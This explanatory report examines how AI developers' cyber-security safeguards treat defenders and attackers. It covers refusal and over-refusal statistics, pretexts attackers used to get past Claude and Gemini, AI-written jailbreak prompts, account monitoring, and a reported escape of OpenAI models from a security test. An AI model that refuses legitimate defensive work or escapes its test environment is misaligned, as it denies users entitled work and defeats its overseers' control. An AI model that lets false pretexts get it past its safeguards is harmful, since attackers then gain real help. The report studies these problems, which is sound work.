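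This rule makes sense for a company's private software. Its own programmers have the source and outsiders normally don't, so having the code is some evidence of permission. It is no evidence for open-source software, which anyone can download. PHP is open source, so the rule would let an attacker search it for flaws like those behind PHP2Shell as freely as a defender. The rule can also block defenders, since a hospital that wants to check a product it has bought may have only the binary. Anthropic concedes that some people have innocent reasons to search binaries for flaws, but it blocks those searches anyway.

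Anthropic's tests suggest another justification for the new line. In one test, models had to find flaws in open-source programs without hints and then exploit them. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1, the less restricted twin of Fable 5.1, made at least some progress in 78.7% of trials, about the same as Opus 5 (79.4%). But it achieved the highest level of exploitation on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. In another test, the models had to exploit flaws in a version of Firefox that lacked some of the usual protections. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, and Opus 5 in 131.

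Fable 5.1 was therefore hardly better than Opus 5 at finding flaws but much better at exploiting them. Anyone could already search source code for flaws with Opus 5, so allowing such searches in Fable 5.1 gave attackers little new help. Allowing exploit development would have given them much more. This argument depends on the extra harm an answer does, so it holds even though nobody knows the purpose of any particular search.

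Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable, but expected significantly fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. Both are possible because the number of wrong blocks depends on where the forbidden area begins and how accurately the classifier recognises it, as well as on the width of the margin. Removing source-code searches from the forbidden area can unblock more requests than a wider margin blocks.

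Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company can offer the model to everyone because of its strong security safeguards. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, but that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's.

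If the new filter stops the same harmful requests as the old one, then the blocks that disappeared all fell on harmless requests, and at least 55% of the previous model's blocks in comparable traffic were unnecessary. This fits the expectation that most flags are wrong when attackers are rare. The inference fails if "as strong" means only that the new filter did equally well on a set of test attacks.

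OpenAI limits the standard version of GPT-6 Astra to defensive tasks such as secure code review (reading code to look for security flaws), according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The standard version refuses almost all requests for a proof of concept. In OpenAI's tests, it completed 2.4% of tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% for the version open to vetted users.

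The standard version can therefore point a defender to suspicious code, but will rarely build the proof of concept that the next steps require. OpenAI warned before the release that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction than the company ultimately wanted. These results date from September, and OpenAI published a *GPT-6.2 System Card* for the next version on 17 November.

GPT-5.6 Sol already refused proofs of concept, and its standard version completed only 5% of the same tasks. The two models differ much more in what they can do for users with access, so the rule now withholds more from both defenders and attackers.

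### What does a 91.5% refusal rate measure?

OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber misuse, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is far larger than the statistical uncertainty, which is about three percentage points either way for Astra and five for Sol.

The test used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts written by other AI models that had been instructed to get past earlier GPT models, so an earlier model's poor result is unsurprising. OpenAI warns that such scores don't represent performance on real traffic. The company took half the prompts from an attacking model it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise its training examples.

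OpenAI tested the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public version, so the 8.5% is not the share of harmful requests that would succeed in practice. But the prompts were fixed in advance, whereas a determined attacker can respond to a refusal by trying something else. OpenAI tests this separately with an automated attacker that adapts over several turns, and the model fails if any attempt succeeds.

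The test's most important omission for the question of purpose is that it contains no legitimate requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model, refused 87.5% of the prompts. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse, including when the request is legitimate.

In a separate test for unnecessary refusals, OpenAI found Astra less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests. But that test covered sensitive topics in general, and harmless and harmful requests are most alike in security work. A test of whether a model can tell defenders from attackers would need requests from both, with reliable information about who had permission. The jailbreak test starts from prompts that OpenAI has already decided the model should refuse, so it measures how reliably Astra refuses them and can't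 show whether OpenAI drew the line in the right place.

### Do the rules enforce purpose?

In live use, both companies mostly enforce rules about activities. This is explicit in Anthropic's categories. It is less obvious at OpenAI, whose written policy would allow an authorised tester to do much that its filters block. For users outside its vetted-access programme, OpenAI's monitor restricts large-scale vulnerability research by AI agents and the development of exploits that combine several flaws, even when the system's owner has given permission.

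A false story about a university assignment or a signed contract should make little difference to a filter based on what the answer would accomplish. The company can test such a filter against examples, and specialists can argue about where the boundary should be without guessing at anyone's motives. Legitimate users can also learn roughly what to expect from a published list of activities, which they can't from a rule against "malicious intent".

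Some activities are much better signs of a user's purpose than others. A ban on building ransomware blocks few honest users, but a ban on writing exploits blocks many. Anthropic and OpenAI block exploit development mainly because it could do so much harm, a reason that would still apply even if nearly everyone who asked were honest.

Rules about activities also miss attackers who want only routine help, such as debugging, which Anthropic lists as benign. A filter can therefore work as intended and still let the model assist an attack.

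OpenAI's system uses evidence about the user in one place. Astra has a second, stricter refusal boundary that OpenAI can switch on for accounts it considers higher-risk. When it is on, the model refuses most of the dual-use requests that the standard policy allows. The rule still concerns activities, but which ones it forbids now depends on how likely OpenAI thinks the user is to mean harm. Because the wording of a request can be identical in both cases, OpenAI has to base that estimate on other evidence.

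## How often are defenders refused, and where do they turn?

The companies' published figures on their filters don't show how often defenders with legitimate requests are refused. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, tried to measure this in March 2026. Their study, *Defensive Refusal Bias*, covers 2,390 requests that students made while defending live systems in a US college competition. The organisers had approved the exercise, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake.

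Three models from 2024 received the requests, each a single message with no earlier conversation. The models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 6.6%. Refusal rates also varied with the wording of the request.

| What the request contained | Refused if present | Refused if absent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% | 11.2% |
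| A sign of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| A sign of authorisation, among requests with attack vocabulary | 50.0% | 28.7% |

The models most often refused requests for help with system hardening (changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack), at a rate of 43.8%. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malware, 22.7% for assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% for responding to an incident. They refused no requests for help with reading logs.

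### Testing the Scale AI figures

A program counted the refusals by searching the answers for set phrases. One of its patterns matched "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware could easily contain. Three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand. The program agreed with their majority label 80% of the time, but it counted 50% of them as refusals, while the researchers counted 35%. These figures imply that the program wrongly counted 35 answers as refusals and missed five real ones.

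The researchers therefore describe their rates as upper bounds. This is probably true of the high rates but may not be true of the overall rate. The program found refusals in half of the 200 answers but in only 12.2% of the full set, so the 200 can't have been typical. If the same error rates apply to the full set, the rate for system hardening would fall from 43.8% to about 31%. The overall rate would stay near 12%, because the refusals the program missed would roughly offset those it wrongly counted. This correction is rough, since it is based on only five missed refusals.

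The finding about authorisation is the most surprising and one of the weakest. The students chose when to mention that they had permission, and may have done so mostly when a request sounded dangerous. The phrases counted as signs of authorisation also included "our network" and "competition", which hardly amount to a claim of permission.

The researchers tried to deal with this by removing the signs of authorisation from refused requests and resubmitting them. The refusal rate for that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But a model can respond differently to the same request, so some refused requests would have succeeded on a second try even if left unchanged. Resubmitting them unchanged would have shown how many.

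The researchers suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of permission with people trying to trick them. That would be sensible, since anyone can claim permission, but it penalises honest users who explain themselves. Not all newer models react this way. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra refused far less often when users said they were doing a university assignment.

Attack vocabulary explains fewer of the refusals than the table suggests. The researchers measured how well various features of a request predicted a refusal using AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen refused request higher than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Attack words and signs of authorisation together reached only 0.572, while a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning reached 0.827.

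Requests containing any of the listed words were nearly three times as likely to be refused, but the published rates imply that only about one request in 20 contained one. Roughly seven refusals in eight therefore involved requests without those words. The models seem to have responded more to a request's subject than to particular words, so deleting a few words from a blocklist would not have helped the students much.

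Not every refusal was clearly a mistake. One student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, and said it was for training a team. The model couldn't verify that purpose, so there was some reason to refuse.

The three models are also more than two years old. They were much less capable at security work than today's models, and their developers had less reason to restrict them. The 12.2% is therefore a fair estimate of how often an earlier generation refused students' everyday requests, but weak evidence of how often current models refuse professionals.

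### What happens when the filters are removed?

In August 2026, OpenAI published results from a test of how often a model completes more advanced requests, such as combining several exploits, getting past a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine.

| Version | What differs | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The public version, with outer filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted users | The same model without the outer filters | 2.0% |
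| GPT-5.5-Cyber | An earlier model for vetted security specialists | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Sol with further training for security work | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters let Sol complete only one more request in 200, so its training alone was enough to cause nearly all the refusals for this kind of work. The filters might have blocked most of the same requests if the model had complied, but it rarely did. OpenAI had to retrain the model to change this. OpenAI says it raised the completion rate in GPT-5.6-Cyber in response to researchers who had met persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber.

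The filters probably matter more for less risky work. OpenAI acknowledges they can block legitimate defence and recommends the unfiltered version of Sol for tasks such as analysing malware and investigating incidents. OpenAI chose the test requests because they were advanced, so the 1.5% doesn't mean that Sol refuses 98.5% of defenders' requests.

For GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI judged purpose when choosing who could use the model, instead of from each request. The 95.0% therefore doesn't mean that the model is better at recognising defenders. One of OpenAI's example requests is for a tool to bypass the prompts that protect passwords stored on a Mac, without specifying whose Mac it is. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied and the other three versions refused.

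### Work that the safeguards stopped

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, met refusals while responding to a cyberattack. AI agents had broken into its systems in July 2026, and its staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models hosted by their developers, which meant sending the models real attack commands and code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), these requests were blocked because the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

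Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that they could run on their own machines. With AI, they finished in hours work that would usually take days. The intruder was a group of OpenAI models that had escaped from a security test.

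In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, Bianco (2026) argues from this case that every refusal during an attack sends an analyst back to working by hand and gives the intruder more time. Bianco says that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost. Its business is working with such models, so most security teams would have found the switch harder. Bianco advises teams to record how often their models refuse and to keep a substitute ready.

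Refusals also interrupt routine maintenance. *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a November post on the blog techtipsy, describes how its writer, an engineer, asked Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product under development. Claude Code found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. Applying for an exemption would have meant submitting an identity document and waiting several working days, with no guarantee of approval.

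Both cases look like mistakes under Anthropic's rules, which classify log analysis and patching as benign. Other complaints are about exploit development, which Anthropic blocks on purpose.

Many researchers need a working exploit to confirm a flaw, so this refusal is the one that matters to them. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026) summarises interviews that the news site TechCrunch published in July. An employee of a smartphone component maker said that the model stopped as soon as it recognised a security task. Some specialists complained that even after vetting, the same request could get a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

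People whose requests were refused are more likely to speak up than people whose requests went through, so these accounts can't show how often refusals happen. Antipov also mentions researchers who don't see the filters as a serious obstacle, because they use AI to explain unfamiliar code or write supporting tools and look for the vulnerabilities themselves. But the complaints are common enough that Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many defenders have experienced high refusal rates.

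Anthropic and OpenAI say that some of the friction for defenders is deliberate, as with Anthropic's safety margin, and that they are reducing it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2. Both companies also run programmes that lift some refusals for vetted users.

This is a reasonable answer to a researcher who wants an exploit, since an attacker could do great harm with it. It is a weaker answer to Hugging Face or the engineer with the one-line fix, because neither asked for a new exploit.

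### Moving to open-weight models

GLM-5.2 is an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that training produces) and run it themselves. The developer can't monitor these copies, filter their answers or withdraw them. Users can also remove any refusals the developer trained into the model, though with GLM-5.2 they may not need to. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the offensive security tasks in a test by SaferAI, a nonprofit.

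Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, told TechCrunch that American restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models such as the GLM family. Confidentiality is another reason to switch to models that run locally. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, a company that trades in exploits, said that his colleagues search for flaws and build exploits on local systems so that the material doesn't leave the company. An unknown vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars. Hugging Face also valued keeping the intruder's data, including stolen credentials, on its own machines. Some of these users would therefore keep using local models even if hosted ones stopped refusing their requests.

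A defender loses little by switching to an open-weight model if it does the job as well. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported tests by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, in which GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. GLM-5.2 cost about half as much to run.

### How far behind are they?

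Government testers found a larger gap. The gap is usually measured as the time between the release of a closed model, whose parameters the developer keeps private, and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short security tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also placed the two models level in its own assessment.

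AISI also has a longer test called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It treats the longer test as weaker evidence because AISI has fewer tests of that kind.

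Price gives little protection against misuse. AISI estimated that one long run of the network test cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 in mid-July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading closed models. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations.

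The gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models was widest for difficult exploits. On ExploitBench, a test based on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it for about 20 of the 41 flaws. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is more favorable about Kimi K3's persistence, reporting that it recovered from failed approaches over long sessions more consistently than GLM-5.2.

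Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap on some tests. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench. Z.ai at first offered the model only to selected security partners, as the American companies do with their strongest models, but later released the weights to everyone.

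Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that an index of security ability from the research group Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. This broader measure is a better guide than the CyberGym result alone, because a model can lead on one test but trail overall.

How much a lag of some months limits an attacker depends on how fast the best models are improving. Recent progress has been so fast that six months can separate a model that always fails at a task from one that always succeeds. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never did. AISI had switched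 off the models' security safeguards for the test, so the results show what the safeguards are holding back.

### Do restrictions delay attackers or burden defenders?

At least one attacker, the intruder behind the October firewall campaign, seems to have used Claude Code as well as DeepSeek and Kimi, but this doesn't prove that a refusal made the intruder switch. Users can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, and they can use DeepSeek and Kimi through hosted services or run them on their own machines. Bianco claims more broadly that state-backed hackers moved to models on their own machines after American companies banned them, but doesn't describe a particular case.

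If refused attackers switch to an open-weight model, the refusal delays them by at most the time that model takes to catch up with the closed one. Suppose a closed model gains a new ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in July. If the closed model refuses everyone except vetted defenders, attackers must wait until July, which gives the defenders six months to find and fix flaws. AISI similarly describes the lag as time to prepare.

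A defender without vetted access gets no such head start and waits until July, as attackers do, for the same tools. The restriction therefore burdens defenders as well as delaying attackers, and its benefit depends on how many maintainers of important software get access during those six months.

The trade-off in refusing a request depends on the task, because a refusal withholds only what the user can't get elsewhere. Open-weight models are already good enough at reading logs and finding ordinary flaws that refusing these tasks barely slows an attacker, though it does slow a defender who has no substitute ready, as Hugging Face found. Refusing to help with difficult exploits withholds much more from both attackers and defenders. The case for restricting exploit development is therefore much stronger than the case for filters that also block forensic work.

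Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, would go further and make the strongest security abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. Saxe also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams watch for them. But attackers may avoid those models partly because of refusals, and some would probably return if the refusals stopped. Exploits also work quickly, so an attacker might do serious damage before the monitors responded.

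Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3's weights offers a partial test of how much harm unrestricted access does. More than a month after the release, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, saw "little public evidence that much has changed". He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked in April. PHP2Shell and a run of other serious vulnerabilities followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

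Lambert points out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page. Such obstacles may explain why a capable open-weight model caused no sudden disaster. A month is also a short time to judge by, since victims often discover a break-in long after it happens.

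Filters on closed models could also become harder to relax as defenders move to open-weight models. Suppose the invented company receives 100 malicious requests and 99,900 legitimate ones. If half the legitimate requests move elsewhere and the malicious ones stay, the malicious share roughly doubles, to about 1 in 500. Stricter blocking then looks more justified, and it drives away more defenders. If attackers leave faster than defenders, the malicious share falls and the company has reason to block less.

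## What do longer records of use reveal that one request does not?

An AI company can usually look beyond a single request to the rest of the conversation, the account's history, and sometimes other accounts that seem to belong to the same people. These records can show facts that a single request lacks, such as whose systems the user is working on and what the user does after gaining access to them.

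| What the company looks at | What it can add | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One request | The task and any stated reason for it | Attackers and defenders may word it identically |
| A conversation | The order of the steps, the target, the user's reaction to a refusal or a working exploit | A legitimate test follows much the same order |
| An account over weeks | The number and type of targets, the scale and timing of the work, whether a fix or a report follows | Several people may share the account, or a thief may be using it |
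| Linked accounts | Work that one group has spread over several accounts | Colleagues at a security firm also share tools and networks |

A longer record helps partly because weak clues add up. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users who ask about security is an attacker, and one user sends 20 requests, each 1.5 times as common among attackers as among defenders. If the requests were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 3,300, and the probability that this user is an attacker would rise from 0.1% to 77%.

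The requests within one job aren't independent. Someone who has just found a flaw will probably ask next how to reproduce it, whatever the purpose, so the second request adds little evidence. If testers and intruders are equally likely to send the same 20 requests in the same order, the likelihood ratio for the whole record is 1, and the record doesn't help tell them apart. A long record therefore helps most when it includes something that defenders seldom do.

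A record also lets a company add up small contributions to an attack. Linder and colleagues call their method "necessary but not sufficient" because it can't add them up. Knowing that one user sent all the requests doesn't help if the company still judges each one separately. OpenAI therefore assesses the security risk of GPT-6 Astra for whole operations and campaigns, including those that combine permissible steps from different sessions, accounts and products.

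### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

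The operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and were carrying out defensive tests. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and no single request showed the whole campaign. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

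The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated how far it extended, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. By then the group had stolen login details and internal data, and there was evidence that it had handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Banning the accounts could not undo the theft or remove intruders from the victims' networks.

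Some patterns in the record were signs of automation, not malice. At its busiest, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which is too fast for a person. An authorised tester using AI agents could produce similar traffic. The group also relied mostly on standard open-source testing tools and had Claude document its findings in detail, much as a tester would for a client.

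The targets and the handling of the data were more revealing. A security firm could have 30 clients, but it would have little reason to sort their confidential data by its value as intelligence. That sorting came late in the attack, after the data had left the victim's databases, so the clearest evidence of purpose appeared after much of the harm was done.

Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaign had been running when the company detected it. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, and we can't infer from this case how many similar campaigns went undetected. The company later improved its classifiers and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

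### What gave later attackers away

Threat reports from 2026 describe attackers whose work looked even more like legitimate research. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that had Claude search security products and network devices for unknown flaws. The group tested the resulting exploits in its own laboratory. One automated workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Security companies also do this kind of research, and one of the group's operators had interned at such a company.

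At the same time, the group was trying to break into the same types of device at several government organisations. It targeted about fifty organisations in all and stole students' personal data from an education-technology company. The combination of laboratory research and attacks on other people's systems revealed the group's purpose. Someone who saw only the laboratory work would have had little reason to stop it. Anthropic doesn't say what first drew its attention to the group.

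Outside intelligence mattered more in a case from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026). APT31, a Chinese state-backed group, told Google's Gemini model that it was a security researcher trying out a testing tool, then had Gemini analyse possible weaknesses in specific American targets. Google writes that this "blurs the line" between a routine security assessment and preparation for an attack. It doesn't explain how it connected the activity with APT31. Security companies had been tracking that group's intrusions for years, however, and an unknown user who sent the same prompts might have passed for a tester.

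Google could also see what happened after one group used Gemini. UNC6418, which Google has not linked to any country, used the model to look for account credentials and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the same accounts receive phishing messages in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. Salespeople and journalists routinely look up email addresses, so the email searches were weak evidence of malicious use until the phishing began.

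The number of prompts can also be a clue. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check proofs of concept. This clue is not a strong one unless we know who sent the prompts, since security firms probably sent similar bursts of prompts in the week of PHP2Shell.

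Technical skill is a poor guide to an operation's purpose or to who is behind it. Anthropic says that sophistication no longer reliably identifies an attacker, because one person with AI can now do work that used to need a well-funded team. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compare a year of Anthropic's cases with a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and also question the traditional assumption that an attacker's skill or range of techniques shows how much risk they pose.

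Even a report to the owner of the vulnerable system does not prove that the user is a defender. Anthropic found an extortionist, apparently connected with the criminal collective ShinyHunters, who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also broken into and extorted. A record with no report or repair is also weak evidence of an attack. Penetration testers often leave repairs to the client and may write their reports without AI, so an honest tester's record can end with a working exploit.

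Sometimes users reveal their purpose in what they write. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), accounts in a covert influence operation had ChatGPT edit work reports that discussed the operation's security precautions. In other cases the decisive evidence comes from outside the user's conversations. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators at the project All Eyes on Wagner. Most of the text had looked like the work of a local journalist. OpenAI (2025) described phishing messages that reportedly came from an email address also used to register a ChatGPT account.

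These cases show that longer records can reveal a user's purpose, but they don't show how often that happens. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, which aren't typical of misuse, and no company can report attackers it didn't detect.

### The same request, different answers

A company that has doubts about an account can restrict it instead of closing it. OpenAI applies Astra's stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers higher-risk and gives the systems that monitor these accounts more context. OpenAI says it has also worked on making Astra's safeguards better at using context from several conversations.

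Two people can therefore send the same request and get different answers. An account's history can justify this, as vetting can, by changing the probability that the user is malicious. Suppose misuse of an answer would do 200 times as much harm as legitimate use would do good. The company should answer if 1 in 1,000 people who ask is malicious. It should refuse if the account's history raises the probability to 1 in 50, because refusing is then better whenever the harm is more than 49 times the benefit.

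OpenAI says that when an account reaches a set level of risk, an automated system reviews it more closely, and sometimes a person does too. Signs of misuse include repeated attempts to combine exploits and vulnerability research on a large scale. OpenAI can monitor the account more closely, move it to a more restrictive setting, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or remove advanced security capabilities. In more serious cases, it suspends or bans the account.

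These intermediate steps make mistakes less harmful, because a defender whom OpenAI wrongly considers risky loses help with some tasks but can keep using the model for others. The steps could also make a mistake worse, though. A defender who needs a proof of concept and is refused will probably rephrase the request and try again, and repeated attempts can make an account look suspicious.

Thousands of people may use a model through a business customer's app that has one account with OpenAI, so restricting that account would affect them all. OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier to each user, so that it can act against one person instead of the whole app. The identifier is optional, and OpenAI depends on the customer to assign it correctly.

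### Slow patterns and fast attacks

A break-in can be over within hours, before a pattern of use has time to emerge. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's September report went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A monitor that needs several days of activity would have detected this only after the damage was done.

Monitoring works better when an operation needs long preparation. Anthropic says it often sees influence operations while their organisers are still planning them and writing material. It stopped one network of about 70 fake news sites before they built a real audience. Lengthy vulnerability research also gives a company time to act, but the company must first recognise that the research is for an attack.

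Late detection still has some value. Anthropic warned organisations targeted by GTG-1002, and companies use what they learn from one campaign to improve their filters against the next. Late detection helps future targets more than those the attacker has already reached.

Attackers can also make an account's record misleading by mixing their activity with the owner's. A French-speaking activist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, spent a month attacking European political parties and related organisations and got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist used only stolen API keys, which are codes that let a program use a model at the account holder's expense, so the activist's traffic was mixed with that of the keys' real owners. If a monitor treats an account's long, harmless history as a reason for trust, the thief's requests benefit too.

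Some attackers don't keep an account long enough to build up a history. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that some register accounts automatically, move from one to the next, and reach models through services that hide their identity. Linking the accounts could recover the longer record, but a mistaken link would attribute someone else's suspicious history to an innocent user.

An attacker can use models from several companies, as the intruder behind the October firewall campaign apparently did, so that each company sees only part of the work. If the attacker runs a model on a private machine, no AI company has a record of that use.

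### Privacy and deleted records

To judge an account over weeks, a company has to keep some information about what the user did. Security professionals have unusually good reasons to object, because their conversations can contain unfixed security flaws, details of clients' networks, or passwords recovered after a break-in. A store of such conversations would be valuable to an intruder, so some defenders already prefer to run models on their own machines.

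OpenAI has agreed not to retain some business customers' data. A filter can still check these customers' requests on arrival, but an investigator can't read the conversations a month later. OpenAI acknowledges a related limit in its monitor for misaligned behaviour, which looks for signs that the model itself is exceeding the user's instructions. Some requests arrive without a lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can check each one but can't join them into one record or automatically pause the conversation.

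A company could keep a running risk score and delete the text it was based on. This would expose less about the user, but a reviewer could no longer check whether the score was fair, and a tester with a good explanation would not know which activity to explain. Old activity would also be harder to reassess when new information arrives, such as the tip about the operation in the Central African Republic.

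### How often do companies suspect the wrong accounts?

There seem to be no published error rates for these judgements. OpenAI has tested how well its misuse monitor flags difficult conversations, but that testing doesn't show how many legitimate users have been wrongly restricted or banned. Anthropic's and Google's threat reports describe attackers the companies caught but don't give the number of innocent accounts their systems flagged.

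The number of defenders wrongly flagged could be large, for the same reason that most flags on single requests are wrong. Malicious accounts may be even rarer than malicious requests, because one attacker can send thousands of requests. Suppose that 100,000 accounts do security work and 10 of them belong to attackers. A monitor that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 1,009 accounts, fewer than 1% of them malicious. Banning every flagged account would shut out about 1,000 defenders to stop nine attackers. Reviewing each one more closely would be easier to justify, if reviewers can find out what the user was authorised to do.

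Most of the monitor's mistakes would affect the users who most resemble attackers. A professional tester may work for several clients in the same month, run automated tools overnight, combine flaws to reach a sensitive system, and never write a patch. Some security companies do large-scale vulnerability research every day, which is one of the activities that can lead OpenAI to act against an account. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause friction, which can also affect long-running tasks and work that doesn't seem directly related to security.

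OpenAI calls action against accounts "a coarse tool" and acknowledges that it may flag valuable defensive work. A signed contract could explain why a tester attacked five companies in a month, but the contract normally isn't in the account's history. OpenAI has therefore expanded its trusted access programmes, which let defenders verify their identity before asking for more advanced help.

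## Can checking who the user is replace judging what the request is for?

A tester can't prove in a prompt that a client has signed a contract. A *trusted access programme* lets the tester show evidence to the AI company once, before the work starts, and then use a model that refuses fewer security requests. Banks do something similar with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify a customer's identity before an account is opened. OpenAI uses the same term for part of its own procedure.

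### From requests to people

OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that could work on its own for hours or days. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) justifies the programme partly on the grounds that single requests can be ambiguous. It also says that other developers, including makers of open-weight models, would soon offer similar abilities, so OpenAI wanted defenders to have them first. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and a limited number of organisations could get more permissive models.

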